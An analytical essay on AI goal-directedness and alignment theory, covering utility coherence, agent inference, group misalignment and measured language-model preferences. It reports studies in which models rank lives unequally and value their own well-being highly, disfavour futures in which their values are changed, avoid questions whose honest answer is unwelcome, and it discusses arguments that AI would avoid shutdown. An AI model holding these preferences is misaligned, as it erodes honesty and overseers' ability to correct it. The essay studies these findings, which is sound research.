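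When chance is involved, the observer can instead give the system a point each time it does what its policy would do given the history so far. If some actions prolong the run, the system must also stop earning points permanently once it departs from the policy. Otherwise it could earn more points by departing and making the run last longer. Skalse and Abate's reward for singling out one policy works in nearly the same way, but a designer uses it to produce a behaviour rather than to explain one.

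Harmless systems, as well as dangerous ones, can maximise a utility function. The twitching creature maximises one, and nobody can exploit it, but it has no interest in gaining resources or resisting interference. Shah uses it to dispute a common inference about very capable AI. An agent with inconsistent preferences can lose out through its own choices, so one might expect a highly intelligent system to act as if it maximised expected utility. Many people then infer that it would pursue some goal relentlessly, and that a small error in the goal would be disastrous.

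AI Impacts replies that coherence arguments still imply a force towards goal-directed behaviour. A system that cares about outcomes but pursues them inconsistently gets less of what it cares about, so it has a reason to become more consistent. Developers who train systems on results also push them towards consistency, because a system that keeps returning to where it started scores badly. Both points seem right, but neither contradicts Shah, because they assume that the system cares about outcomes or that developers train it to produce them, and the mathematics of utility doesn't imply either assumption.

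Limiting what the utility function may depend on makes the claim less empty. Suppose a robot chooses Careful over Stay, Stay over Fast, and Fast over Careful. No utility function over the three plans fits these choices, but one does fit if the observer counts "Fast when Careful was available" and "Fast when Stay was available" as different outcomes. As with Wellman and Doyle's raincoat, whether a utility function fits depends on how finely the observer describes the options.

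Even a sensible limit can leave several goals possible. A robot that always takes the Careful route doesn't show how it ranks Stay and Fast, so the owner can't tell whether its goal is aligned with her until somebody locks the gate and the robot has to choose between those two.

### Agents and devices

The philosopher Daniel Dennett proposed a stricter standard. We are justified in treating something as having beliefs and desires when doing so helps us predict what it will do. Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, discuss three of his examples:

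- A falling stone might "want" to reach the ground, but that doesn't explain why its path is a parabola. Newton's laws predict the path directly.
- A thermostat is a borderline case. "If it's too cold, start heating" and "keep the temperature near the setting" are about equally simple descriptions.
- A game-playing computer strongly invites a description in terms of goals. The policy network in AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, can choose good moves without searching ahead. A mechanical description of it would be a huge list of numbers, but "it wants to win" is short.

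Orseau and colleagues turn the comparison into a calculation. A *device* is a rule that maps inputs to outputs. An *agent* has a reward function and usually takes the action that is best for it. They work out how probable the observed behaviour is under a weighted mixture of devices and under a weighted mixture of agents. Starting from even odds, Bayes' rule gives

P(agent | behaviour) = P(behaviour | agent) / [P(behaviour | agent) + P(behaviour | device)].

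They tested this on a simulated object moving on a grid with walls and four coloured balloons. A device could react only to its own last move and the kind of square in front of it, which makes 24 possible situations. An agent could have one of four goals, each to reach a particular balloon. In the table, "surprise" is the negative natural logarithm of the behaviour's probability, so a lower number means a better explanation.

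| Behaviour | Surprise if a device | Surprise if an agent | Probability of an agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs in circles for 25 steps | 18.0 | 37.5 | about 0 |
| Goes straight to a balloon | 18.2 | 11.3 | over 0.99 |
| Takes 66 steps to a balloon 36 steps away | 83.5 | 72.0 | over 0.99 |
| Turns whenever it meets a wall | 20.1 | 45.6 | about 0 |
| Heads for one balloon, then for another | 64.5 | 30.3 | over 0.99 |
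| Moves at random for 100 steps | 141.6 | 144.1 | 0.08 |

These results mostly match intuition. The direct path to a balloon is about 940 times as probable for an agent as for a device. The clumsy path still counts as an agent's, because the balloon is hard to reach by accident. Neither explanation fits random movement well.

The result in the fifth row depends on Orseau and colleagues' assumption that agents can change goals partway. Without it, the agent explanation has a surprise of 92.1, which is worse than the device explanation's. The object's path is the same in both calculations, so the verdict changes only because the observer has considered another kind of agent. The wall-following object raises a similar question, because someone might say it wants to avoid walls, which wasn't one of the four goals. Orseau and colleagues think a simple reactive rule accounts for it better.

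Dennett's standard rules out the all-purpose utility function because that function is as long as a full record of the behaviour and can't predict what comes next. Preferring simple explanations has the same effect, but it doesn't always separate agents from devices. Orseau and colleagues consider an ideal version of this preference, in which an explanation's weight halves with every extra bit in its program. A device's program can contain a planner and a goal, so a device can imitate any agent with a program that is longer by a fixed amount.

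They suggest also penalising explanations that take a long time to compute. If this penalty doesn't count the time agents spend planning, almost everything may start to look like an agent, so they propose counting each goal's length twice. This is a reasonable fix, but what counts as an agent still depends partly on the observer. They accept this and call their definition of agency relative.

### Measuring goal-directedness

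*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) also starts from Dennett but replaces the choice between two explanations with a score. The score measures how well one can predict a system's behaviour by assuming that it optimises a utility function U, with any degree of competence.

For a single decision with n possible actions, the predicted probability of action a is proportional to e^(βU(a)), where U(a) is the action's expected utility. The number β represents competence. At β = 0 the system chooses at random, and as β grows it almost always takes the best action. Among all policies with a given expected utility, this one is the most random, so it assumes as little else as possible about the system. The score is

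the maximum over β of the average of [ln p_β(a) − ln(1/n)],

which measures how much better the prediction is than a uniform guess. For a series of decisions, the scores add up.

Their example is a mouse with cheese on its left or right. Suppose it moves towards the cheese 80% of the time. The best prediction gives that move a probability of 0.8, and its average log probability is −0.50. Predicting with a fair coin gives −0.69, so the mouse scores the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always moves towards the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum.

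A mouse that always goes away from the cheese also scores 0.69, because β can be negative. MacDermott and colleagues defend this because reliably doing badly is no accident either, though they mention that such behaviour could get a negative score. An owner would want the negative score, because without it a courier that always did the opposite of what she wanted would get the same top score, relative to her utility function, as one that always did what she wanted.

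If the observer doesn't know U, the measure takes the highest score over a class of utility functions. Shah's argument then applies again, because any policy without randomness gets the maximum score when the class includes utility functions over its own actions. MacDermott and colleagues avoid this by letting the observer consider only utility functions over other things, such as the states of the world. They note that measuring how goal-directed a language model is towards the text it outputs would reveal little. This caution also matters for researchers who fit utility functions to such models' answers.

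They tested the measure in a small grid world with a goal square in one corner and a cliff along the top edge. Wind sometimes pushes the agent one square towards the cliff. As they made the agent's behaviour more random, its score fell towards zero, whether measured against the actual reward or the best-fitting utility function.

In a second experiment, they enlarged the goal region to up to four squares along each of two edges and studied the best policy for each size. The score relative to the actual reward fell, because reaching a larger target is weaker evidence that the agent is trying to reach it. The score for the best-fitting utility function stayed high, because the agent always headed for the nearest goal squares, and a utility function that assigned value only to those squares predicted its behaviour better than the actual reward did. An observer who took the best fit as the agent's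 goal would have been wrong about what the designer had rewarded.

The measure can also give means higher scores than ends. MacDermott and colleagues prove that if actions affect a target only through some intermediate variables, the system is at least as goal-directed towards those variables as towards the target. This is useful in practice because a system with goals for next week must also appear to have goals for tomorrow, and an observer can look for the shorter-term goals first. But an observer who assumes that the highest-scoring goal is the system's actual goal may mistake a means for an end, much as Marklund and colleagues' reward learner did.

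The calculation also requires running various policies in the system's environment, which may be impractical for large problems. Two nearly identical policies can get very different scores if a single different action at the start leads them into different parts of the environment. A low score may mean only that nobody tested the relevant goal.

*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (Rajcic and Søgaard, 2025) argues that problems like these are more fundamental, and that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. Some of its cases involve goals that the system can't affect. If there is no cheese in the maze, every path is equally good for getting cheese, so wandering at random looks the same as searching. MacDermott and colleagues' measure gives a score of 0 here. Rajcic and Søgaard object that 0 is also the highest score available, so all behaviours are equally goal-directed.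 This objection seems weak, because the score represents evidence and there is none in this case.

Their point about *granularity* is more serious. A mouse that runs to some cheese may want that particular piece, any cheese, or just to stop being hungry. It may want to eat the cheese now or to claim it for later. More generally, a system that aims at a set of conditions is hard to distinguish from one that aims at the same set plus one more condition. Swapping the cheese for bread would settle one of these questions, but endlessly many others would remain.

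Other agents complicate matters further. Rajcic and Søgaard imagine two mice that can both smell the cheese and watch each other move. If the first mouse turns away from the cheese, it may be bluffing or may have a poor sense of smell. To decide which, the second mouse has to consider how the first one reasons, including how it reasons about the second mouse. Game theory has methods for such situations, but the computation they require grows exponentially with the number of possible decisions.

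Rajcic and Søgaard describe two other approaches that try to overcome the limits of observing behaviour. Everitt and colleagues (2025) first estimate what an agent is capable of, then compare its behaviour on a task with the best it could have done, to distinguish inability from unwillingness. Xu and Rivera (2024) instead train a classifier on the internal activity of models that learned from sparse or dense feedback, and treat training on sparse feedback as a sign of goal-directedness. Rajcic and Søgaard think that examining a model's internals avoids some problems of behavioural definitions but not the problem of granularity, since the researcher still has to choose which goals to look for.

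The paper is right that there is no single correct score, but this matters less than its title suggests. Two observers who agree on the environment, the candidate goals and the variables will get the same score and can use it to compare systems. But they can't conclude from a low score that a system has no goals, or from a high score that they have found the goal it would pursue in other environments.

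### A part with a goal of its own

Some systems consist of parts that send each other instructions. Suppose the courier has a main planner, whose goal is to deliver the parcel, and a separate module for opening gates. The planner sends the module an instruction to unlock the gate. The module switches on a radio, which has no effect on the gate, and then unlocks the gate with the key. The robot goes through and delivers the parcel.

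The module's program might explain the radio in at least two ways:

- Its goal is "the gate is unlocked", and its list of methods wrongly includes switching on the radio. It tries the radio, sees that the gate is still locked, and tries the key.
- Its goal is "the gate is unlocked and enjoyment is true", and switching on the radio makes "enjoyment" true.

On this trip, the two programs behave identically, but switching on the radio is a mistake in the first and a sensible step towards a goal that the planner doesn't share in the second. (Naming a variable "enjoyment" doesn't mean the module enjoys anything.) Sending the robot to a gate that is already open can tell the programs apart, because the first module then has nothing to do, while the second still switches on the radio.

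Even if the test shows that the second program is the right one, it remains unclear what the robot as a whole prefers. Say the owner likes a quiet delivery best, then a noisy delivery, then none.

| Reading of the robot | Ranking for the whole | Aligned with the owner? |
|---|---|---|
| It wants deliveries, and the module is a fault | Quiet > Noisy > None | yes |
| It wants both deliveries and music | Noisy > Quiet > None | no |
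| It is two agents with different goals | no single ranking | only the parts can be judged |

All three readings fit everything the robot does, and they still fit once we have read its program. The strict condition gives different answers because it applies to descriptions, and this machine has several. The second reading is the most useful for predicting the noise, while the first or third is better for repairing the robot because it directs attention to the module.

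More structure can favour one reading. If the robot has a component that reviews its performance and deletes goals such as "enjoyment", that supports the first reading. If the reviewing component leaves the radio alone, that supports the second. The part's independence also matters. If the module were a human employee who liked music while she worked, it would be odd to call her a fault in the company. Companies also have legal and personnel departments that protect some of their employees' interests at the expense of profit, so even "the company wants to maximise profit" is only one reading. If no component settles the matter, several readings may be equally good.

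### Groups and institutions

With a group, an observer can stop looking for one overall goal and ask how far its members disagree. Kierans, Ghosh and colleagues (2024), in *Quantifying Misalignment Between Agents*, define misalignment for a population that may include people, AI systems or both. It is the probability that two randomly chosen members have conflicting goals on a particular subject. In the simplest case, every member has at most one goal, any two different goals conflict, and having no goal conflicts with nothing. The probability is then

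the sum of 2 × |Gᵢ| × |Gⱼ| over all pairs of different goals, divided by n²,

where |Gᵢ| is the number of members with goal i and n is the size of the population.

Suppose a street has ten residents. Six want couriers to put quiet first, three want speed, and one doesn't care. The formula gives 2 × 6 × 3 / 100 = 0.36. (It allows for drawing the same resident twice. Excluding that raises the figure to 0.40, but the difference disappears in large populations.)

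This approach specifies whom a system is misaligned with and on what subject. Kierans and colleagues observe that Facebook's AI is largely aligned with the company's shareholders on corporate value, while Americans on the political right accuse it of suppressing free speech and those on the left accuse it of spreading disinformation. But the measure counts agents without weighting them by power. If 1,000 people agree on a goal and one AI system has a conflicting goal, misalignment is about 0.002, whether the system runs a thermostat or a power grid.

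*Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025) considers groups with more structure. It argues that an AI system can be perfectly aligned with the organisation that operates it and still cause harm, because the organisation's goals may conflict with those of other people and institutions. In its main example, a person uses an app because she wants meaningful connection with others. The recommendation system represents this desire as engagement, the company as daily active users, and the market as quarterly revenue, with each measure leaving out more of what she wanted.

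The strict condition helps locate the fault in such a chain. If the AI shares every strict preference of the company, and the company shares every strict preference of the user, then the AI also shares all of the user's. Over a fixed set of options, an AI aligned with the company can therefore be misaligned with the user only if the company is too. In that case, improving the AI's alignment with the company won't help the user, and may make things worse by making the company more effective.

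Aligned parts can also produce a bad result without any faulty link. Suppose two owners share a lawn, and each has a courier robot that can drive across it or go round. Each owner ranks the possibilities in the same way:

1. Only my robot crosses.
2. Both robots go round.
3. Both robots cross.
4. Only the other robot crosses.

Each owner is better off if her robot crosses, whatever the other robot does. If each robot is perfectly aligned with its owner and they decide independently, both will therefore cross, even though both owners would prefer that neither did. An observer who inferred a goal for the pair from its behaviour might conclude that its first choice is for both robots to cross, which is not the first choice of either owner.

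Edelman and colleagues conclude that designers should align institutions and AI systems together, using richer descriptions of what people value than preference rankings provide. They rely on examples and conceptual argument, so they don't establish how much of the harm from AI comes from institutions. On the shared lawn, the institutional remedy is a rule against crossing. If both robots had to follow it, both owners would get their second choice instead of their third, and neither robot's ranking of the four outcomes would change.

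## Preferences measured in language models

Developers train a large language model first to predict text and then to follow instructions. This training rewards some answers over others, but developers do not write a utility function into the model. Researchers can still ask the model many times to choose between outcomes, such as a carbon tax and a cure for a disease, and check whether a utility function fits its answers. The fitted function is a system-level description of the model.

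*Utility Engineering* (Mazeika, Yin and colleagues, 2025) measured preferences in 18 open models and five proprietary ones. The models date from 2023 and 2024 and include GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Grok 2 and several sizes of Llama and Qwen.

### From choices to numbers

The researchers wrote 500 outcomes as short sentences, such as "You receive a kayak" and "Global poverty rates decline by 10%". They showed the model two outcomes at a time, asked which implied state of the world it would prefer, and required it to answer "A" or "B". They usually repeated each prompt ten times, with the model's output set to vary, and then swapped the order of the options. They used the share of answers favouring x over y as the probability that the model prefers x to y.

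There are 124,750 pairs of 500 outcomes, so a program chooses which pairs to ask about. It looks for pairs of outcomes that have had few comparisons so far and have similar estimated utilities.

A *random-utility model* turns the shares into numbers. It treats the utility of an outcome as a fresh draw, each time the question comes up, from a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ². The probability of choosing x over y is then

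P(x ≻ y) = Φ( (μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)) ),

where Φ(z) is the chance that a standard normal variable falls below z. Suppose a model's choices among the courier's plans fit means of 1.5 for Careful, 1 for Stay and 0 for Fast, each with a variance of 0.5. The formula then predicts Careful over Stay 69% of the time, Stay over Fast 84% and Careful over Fast 93%. Fitting runs the other way, from the observed shares to the means and variances that match them best.

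Some models keep choosing "A", or keep choosing "B", even when the two outcomes are swapped. Averaging over both orders produces a 50–50 split, which is counted as indifference. Mazeika and colleagues argue that this interpretation is justified because averaging makes the fitted utilities much better at predicting other choices. Their argument is reasonable for a model that answers most questions consistently, but a model that ignored the outcomes would also look indifferent.

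### How coherent the choices are

Any behaviour fits some utility function, so Mazeika and colleagues held back some comparisons and checked how often the fitted utilities predicted the model's choices. They also measured how decisive each model was, and how often its preferences among three randomly chosen outcomes formed a cycle.

All three scores improved with capability, as measured by MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. In the largest models, fewer than 1% of triples formed a cycle, compared with the 25% expected if a fair coin toss decided each pair.

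Further tests looked for more structure than a bare ranking:

- In more capable models, the utility of a gamble came closer to the average utility of its outcomes, as the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms require.
- Simple linear formulas could increasingly recover the fitted utilities from a model's internal activity.
- In 20 small scenarios where one state leads to another with some probability, larger models' utilities for the early states increasingly fitted what those states were likely to lead to. The fit was much worse when the probabilities were unrealistic, for example when hard work made a promotion less likely.

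The last result means that a fitted utility can mix what a model values as an end with what it values as a means. A high utility for "you work hard" may reflect only the value of the promotion that hard work leads to. The reward learner in Marklund and colleagues' work made a similar error when it treated value as reward.

The basic finding holds on newer models. Zhou and Ackerman (2026) repeated the procedure in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* on seven models, including DeepSeek V3.2, GPT-5.4 mini and Kimi K2.5, with outcomes about religions, animals, countries and policies. The fitted utilities predicted 94.4% of held-out choices on average, and at least 88.9% for every model and subject.

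It is less certain that a single ranking explains the choices. If it does, and the noise is the same for every outcome, the choice probabilities must obey *strong stochastic transitivity*: when x beats y at least half the time, and y beats z at least half the time, x must beat z at least as often as the larger of those two rates. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) finds significant violations in every combination of model and dataset it tested, and concludes that no single ranking with such noise can explain them. High predictive accuracy doesn't contradict this, since accuracy depends only on which option usually wins, not on how often it wins.

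The model that Mazeika and colleagues fit can account for choices that break the rule, because it gives each outcome its own variance. If the variance of Careful rises from 0.5 to 8.5 in the example above, Careful beats Stay 57% of the time, Stay beats Fast 84%, and Careful beats Fast only 69%. These rates break the rule, although the means still give one ranking. But when the utility of Careful varies this much between answers, it is hard to say how "one ranking with noise" differs from several rankings.

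### Rankings that people would reject

To compare lives, Mazeika and colleagues asked about different numbers of people from each group and fitted a curve,

U(N) = a ln N + b,

with separate values of a and b for each group. Two quantities are worth the same if their utilities are equal. By this calculation, GPT-4o would exchange about ten American lives for one Japanese life, and about ten Christian lives for one atheist life. It also ranked its own well-being above that of a middle-class American.

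Someone who values all lives equally is indifferent between saving one American and saving one Japanese person, so ranking one above the other would not count as misalignment under the strict condition. But she strictly prefers saving nine people to saving one. The fitted utilities value one Japanese life as much as ten American lives, so they rank saving one Japanese person above saving nine Americans and are misaligned with her.

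The exchange rate can make a weak preference look extreme. Suppose a is 0.2 for both countries and the utility of each outcome has a variance of 0.5. An exchange rate of ten to one then requires a utility gap of only 0.46 between equal numbers of Japanese and American lives, which means the model would choose the Japanese life about 68% of the time. If the choice were between one Japanese life and nine American lives, the model would choose the one life about 51% of the time. The main fault in this hypothetical case is that the model barely responds to the number of people, which is troubling but is a different problem from a strong preference for Japanese lives.

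The prompt also leaves room for doubt, because it asks which state of the world the model would prefer without saying that the people in the other option will die. It doesn't offer GPT-4o an exchange, so "would exchange" is an interpretation of the curves.

Larger models also gave lower rankings to outcomes in which an AI gained coercive power, which is reassuring. But they did the same for futures in which their own strong preferences had been reversed. Mazeika and colleagues interpret this as falling *corrigibility*, or willingness to accept changes to one's values, though they add that it doesn't show models actively resisting such changes. Most models' utilities for 150 American policy proposals clustered on the left of the political range.

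They then tried to rewrite a model's preferences to match those of a simulated *citizen assembly*, a group of ordinary people chosen to be representative. For each question, Llama 3.3 70B voted as each of six citizens with profiles drawn from US census data. The researchers trained a smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, to reproduce the votes on about 10,200 questions. On 2,550 questions kept out of training, its agreement with the majority rose from 73.2% to 90.6%.

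So training can change a model's answers to such questions, including questions it wasn't trained on. Whether the new answers are aligned with people depends on how well a language model can impersonate people. In *Randomness, Not Representation*, Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) asked five models to answer opinion surveys as people from particular countries would. The models' answers were about six times as far from the human answers as different countries' answers were from each other. An optimised prompt cut the ratio to about 1.9. A simulated assembly may therefore pass on the preferences of the model simulating it instead of the public's.

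### Changing the question

Khan and colleagues also tested whether a model's apparent values stay the same when a question's format changes in ways that shouldn't matter. They put 180 survey questions to GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Llama 3.1 405B and Mistral Large, sometimes reversing the order of the answers or asking for a number instead of the answer's text. On a scale from 0 to 1, these changes often shifted the models' answers by more than 0.114, the standard deviation between countries in human answers.

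In a second experiment, GPT-4o rewrote job application cover letters in pairs of opposed styles, such as individualist and collectivist, along six cultural dimensions. The five models then judged 600 pairs under varying instructions.

| What changed | Effect, smallest to largest dimension | Dimensions with p < 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| Comparing two letters or rating each alone | 0.025 to 0.168 | 3 of 6 |
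| A scale of 4, 5 or 6 points | 0.031 to 0.088 | 4 of 6 |
| Role of hiring manager, applicant or career coach | 0.064 to 0.367 | 3 of 6 |
| Giving reasons before the rating or not | 0.015 to 0.770 | 3 of 6 |

These effects weight each condition's average by its share of the data, so they are not plain differences between averages and can't be compared directly with the 0.114. Some changes in the table are also not trivial, since a hiring manager and an applicant could sensibly want different letters. But asking for reasons first should not reverse a settled preference, and on one dimension, long-term versus short-term orientation, it moved the ratings more than any other change did.

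Mazeika and colleagues found the opposite in their own checks. They translated the questions into six other languages, added typos, rephrased the request, relabelled the options and placed the question within pages of software code. The utilities of GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini correlated highly across all these versions.

The two sets of results conflict less than they seem to. Mazeika and colleagues kept the forced choice between two options in all their variations, whereas Khan and colleagues changed which answers were available and how the model reached them. A correlation calculated across very different outcomes can also stay high when similar outcomes, such as lives in neighbouring countries, swap ranks.

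Khan and colleagues tested the exchange rates by asking GPT-4o to compare lives in 11 countries, once on a four-point scale that forces a preference and once on a five-point scale with "no preference" in the middle. The four-point scale produced a hierarchy of countries, but on the five-point scale GPT-4o chose "no preference" for every pair.

Khan and colleagues conclude that the hierarchy is largely a product of the forced choice. Another possibility is that developers trained the model to give neutral answers to questions about nationality, in which case the neutral option hides a tendency that the forced choice brings out. Mazeika and colleagues similarly note that GPT-4o might deny favouring any country if asked directly. Neither answer is the true one by default. The forced ranking would be the relevant one if a hospital used the model to rank patients and allowed no ties, but the neutral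 answer would matter more if the model could refer ties to a doctor.

*LLMs Contain Multitudes* (2026) reports that the context in which a company deploys a model also changes how the model ranks countries. An audit of the model without that context may therefore measure preferences that its users never encounter.

### From choosing to acting

A model gives up nothing by picking option A in a questionnaire. *Utility Engineering* went further by asking open questions, such as which painting to save from a burning museum. The largest models named the option with their highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time. But naming a painting is still only answering a question, and Llama 3.1 8B, the small model that the researchers retrained, named its highest-utility option on only 36.6% of questions before the training and 30.0% after it.

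Economists distinguish *stated* preferences, which people report, from *revealed* preferences, which their choices show. *Alignment Revisited* (2025) applied the distinction to language models by comparing the principles the models state with the decisions they make in detailed scenarios. In *AI Revealed Preferences* (2026), Wang, Lobanova and colleagues object that a decision about an imaginary trolley is still hypothetical. In their experiments, 20 models, up to GPT-5.4, chose between two tasks and then had to do the one they chose.

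More capable models again had fewer cycles and stronger preferences. They were also more inclined to choose the shorter version of a task when it was tedious, such as sorting words alphabetically, than when it was creative. All 20 models avoided questions whose honest answer would be unwelcome. The estimated effect implies that models choose such a question over an otherwise similar task only about one time in seven. This is a misaligned preference with practical consequences if the person asking wants the truth and the model can choose what to work on.

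These choices are more than stated preferences because the model has to do the task, but they don't show that it would work towards an outcome it ranks highly. Zhou and Ackerman tested this directly by having each of seven models write essays, grant abstracts, reports on technical incidents and translations for an imaginary competition. The prompt included a promise that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the entry won. One version named an outcome near the top of that model's own ranking, and the other named one near the bottom. Three other models judged which entry was better without seeing the promise.

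The same method tested other differences between prompts.

| Prompt compared | With | Wins for the first (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| High-ranked outcome | Low-ranked outcome | 51.2% (48.7–53.6) |
| Plea to make an effort | No plea | 76.8% (71.8–81.8) |
| "World-class" writer | "Skilled" writer | 61.2% (57.1–65.7) |
| Harmful cause | No cause | 40.5% (35.7–45.3) |

Outcomes that the models ranked highly made no detectable difference to the quality of their writing across 8,400 pairs of texts. Larger gaps in utility didn't help, and neither did letting the models reason before writing essays. Even the prospect of saving 1,000 lives produced no better work than a competition with nothing at stake. The plea for effort did improve the writing, so the models could produce better work and the judges could detect it.

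*Do LLMs Have Desires?*, a post about the study, reports that these models rated people from sub-Saharan Africa far above Western Europeans, and atheists and Muslims far above Christians. These disturbing rankings did not affect how well the models wrote, at least in this experiment.

The models wrote worse when winning would fund harmful causes, which Zhou and Ackerman chose because developers had probably trained models to avoid them. So a consequence named in a prompt can affect a model's work, even though the consequence's position in a fitted ranking did not predict the effect. Zhou and Ackerman left out the most advanced models because of the cost.

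Slama, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?*, argue that a model can't strategically pursue a misaligned goal, for instance by deliberately underperforming, unless its preferences influence its behaviour. According to Zhou and Ackerman's summary of the results, models' preferences matched their donation advice and refusals, but had mixed or no effects on task performance. *Value Leakage* (2026) found that models persisted for different lengths of time with a task that led to a donation, depending on who would receive the money. Persisting with a task is closer to what people mean by pursuing a goal than answering "A" or "B" is.

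Preferences can also change between a questionnaire and a game. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) estimated how much models cared about a partner's payoff and about the environment, first from a questionnaire of standard one-off choices and then from games in which each player's result depends on the other's moves. Both concerns appeared weaker in the games. Every model's estimated weight on the environment was high in the questionnaire and substantially lower in the games.

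One remedy is to infer preferences from the decisions that matter. In *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) ask a model for a decision and its probabilities for the unknown facts, then look for the costs that best explain the decision. Suppose a model puts the chance of an infection at 20% and recommends treatment. If it is minimising expected cost, it must count a missed infection as at least four times as bad as needless treatment. A doctor can check a number like that against her own judgement. Wang and colleagues report that this work found only moderate coherence.

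### What a fitted utility function establishes

If a utility function predicts choices that were not used to fit it, the model's answers to that kind of question follow a pattern that can be compared with what people want. If the function ranks one life above nine, that ranking is misaligned, whether or not anything in the model counts as a desire. This is a practical problem wherever someone uses the model to make choices of the same kind.

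A ranking measured from a model's answers doesn't establish that the model will pursue that ranking elsewhere. Mazeika and colleagues write of "genuine internal utilities", and they found that a model's internal activity encodes the utility values, which suggests that the ranking is more than a quirk of the answer format. But a program can represent how good an outcome is without acting to bring it about, just as a chess commentator can judge a position without playing.

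To show that a model pursues the outcomes it ranks highly, a test has to hold the task fixed, change only what success would bring about, and measure whether the model's effort, persistence or refusals follow its ranking. Zhou and Ackerman's result is good evidence against such pursuit in short writing tasks. It is much weaker evidence about agents that work for hours, choose their own intermediate steps and can abandon a task, because persistence has been found to depend on the outcome in that setting.

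## Why no formal language rules out misaligned goals

A designer who writes a goal by hand, or sets up a program to learn one, chooses a *formal language* for it, which is the set of descriptions from which the designer or the program may pick. The goal might be a list of facts, a Markov reward or a ranking of policies. Nobody chooses such a language for the preferences that a language model acquires in training. A short argument suggests that no formal language contains only aligned goals, unless its designer has already built information about people into it.

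### The argument

Take one person and a fixed set of options. The argument has three premises:

1. The language contains a description that is aligned with her.
2. She strictly prefers some option x to some other option y.
3. The language is *closed under reversal*: for every description in it, the language also contains one that ranks each pair of options the other way round.

The aligned description must rank x above y, by the strict condition. The language also contains a description that ranks y above x, by the third premise. That description is misaligned with every strict preference she has.

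If the first premise fails, the language can't express a goal that suits the person using it, so it is of little use to her. The second premise fails only if she has no strict preferences among the options. The third premise holds for most of the languages described so far.

Negating a condition reverses the ranking it gives. "Delivered" ranks Fast and Careful above Stay, so "not delivered" ranks Stay above both. Negation also reverses rankings by probability, because the chance that a condition fails is 1 minus the chance that it holds. Reversing an ordered list of conditions requires negating each one. Giving "undamaged" priority over "delivered" put the courier's four plans in the owner's order, so giving "damaged" priority over "not delivered" puts them in the opposite order: Botch, Fast, Stay, Careful.

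With rewards, the designer changes the sign. If a run earns r₀, r₁, r₂ and so on under the reward R, its return under −R is

−r₀ − γr₁ − γ²r₂ − … = −G.

The average of −G is minus the average of G, so every policy's value under −R is minus its value under R. For the courier, −R deducts 10 points for a delivery but adds half a point for every minute out and 12 points for ruining the flower bed.

| Plan | Value under R | Value under −R |
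|---|---|---|
| Careful | 5 | −5 |
| Stay | 0 | 0 |
| Fast | −4.5 | 4.5 |

If the robot isn't limited to these three plans, it can score even higher under −R by wrecking the bed and then driving around with the parcel until its battery dies.

At the system level, the designer just reads the ranking of policies from the bottom up.

Nothing about the form of −R shows that it is misaligned. If R is a Markov reward, so is −R. The von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms hold for a preference relation exactly when they hold for its reverse. The same is true of the fifth axiom that Bowling and colleagues added, because it only requires indifference between two gambles. Reward learning has the same symmetry. If somebody swaps the labels on every recorded choice, −r̂ fits the swapped data exactly as well as r̂ fits the original data.

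Limits on what a language can express don't help rule out misaligned goals either, because if a language can express the reverse of every goal it expresses, any limit that excludes a goal also excludes its reverse. For example, no Markov reward for the two houses ranks LL and RR above LR and RL, and none gives the reverse ranking.

Abel and Ho list eleven goal languages, from Markov rewards to temporal logic and reward-producing programs. They compare the languages by how easily a program can use them, for example in dynamic programming, and by how much they can express. Both criteria matter to a designer, but neither depends on whether anybody holds the preferences expressed.

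### Languages that are not closed under reversal

Some formal languages can express a goal but not its opposite. In classical planning, a goal is a list of required facts. No such list can state the opposite of "the parcel is at the door and the flower bed is intact", which is that at least one of these facts is false. But "the flower bed is flattened" may be one of the available facts, in which case a designer can require it.

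Another example is a language that forbids negative rewards in a world where staying at home earns nothing. This language can express the courier's original 10-point reward but not its opposite, which would have to score both Careful and Fast below zero. But the 10-point reward is itself misaligned with the owner because it ranks Fast first.

A third language might allow only concave utility functions of money, to keep an agent from gambling. Flipping a curved concave function upside down makes it convex, so the language excludes the flipped function. But a straight line is concave whichever way it slopes, so the language still includes "the less money, the better".

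So closure under reversal is sufficient for a language to contain misaligned goals, but not necessary. The weaker claim that every description is misaligned with some possible person requires no closure. If a description ranks x strictly above y, it is misaligned with anyone who strictly prefers y to x. If it ranks nothing strictly, it is misaligned with anyone who has a strict preference.

A language can still be safe for one particular person. The simplest such language contains only the description "Careful, then Stay, then Fast". This is how the courier's owner ranks the options, so she can't express a misaligned goal in it, but the language's designer had to know her ranking first.

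### Possible and likely

The argument establishes only that misaligned goals are possible. Concluding that a designer or a training process will end up with one requires an assumption about probabilities, and a theorem by Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar shows how much depends on that assumption. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) examines the theorem as part of a wider critique of arguments that AI systems would resist being turned off.

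Suppose an agent reaches a state it never met in training, where one action shuts it down for good and others lead to states it can keep revisiting. If shutting down is best under some reward function, swapping the reward for being shut down with the reward for one of the revisitable states makes it no longer best, as long as the agent discounts the future little enough. Every reward function that favours shutdown therefore has a counterpart that doesn't, and it has more counterparts when there are more revisitable states. Neither of the swapped states came up in training, so both reward functions fit the training equally well. If the agent is equally likely to have learned any reward function that fits, it will probably avoid shutdown.

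Thorstad rejects the assumption of equal likelihood. Somebody who has learned not to steal will walk away from an unattended albino snake, even if she has never seen one. He argues that modern AI systems also learn general features, such as what theft is, and apply them to new cases. His criticism seems right, and it applies equally to anyone who counts the goals in a language and concludes that most AI systems will be misaligned. But it relies on what the system has learned from people, so it doesn't show that a formal language alone could rule out misaligned goals.

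### Allowing only harmless goals

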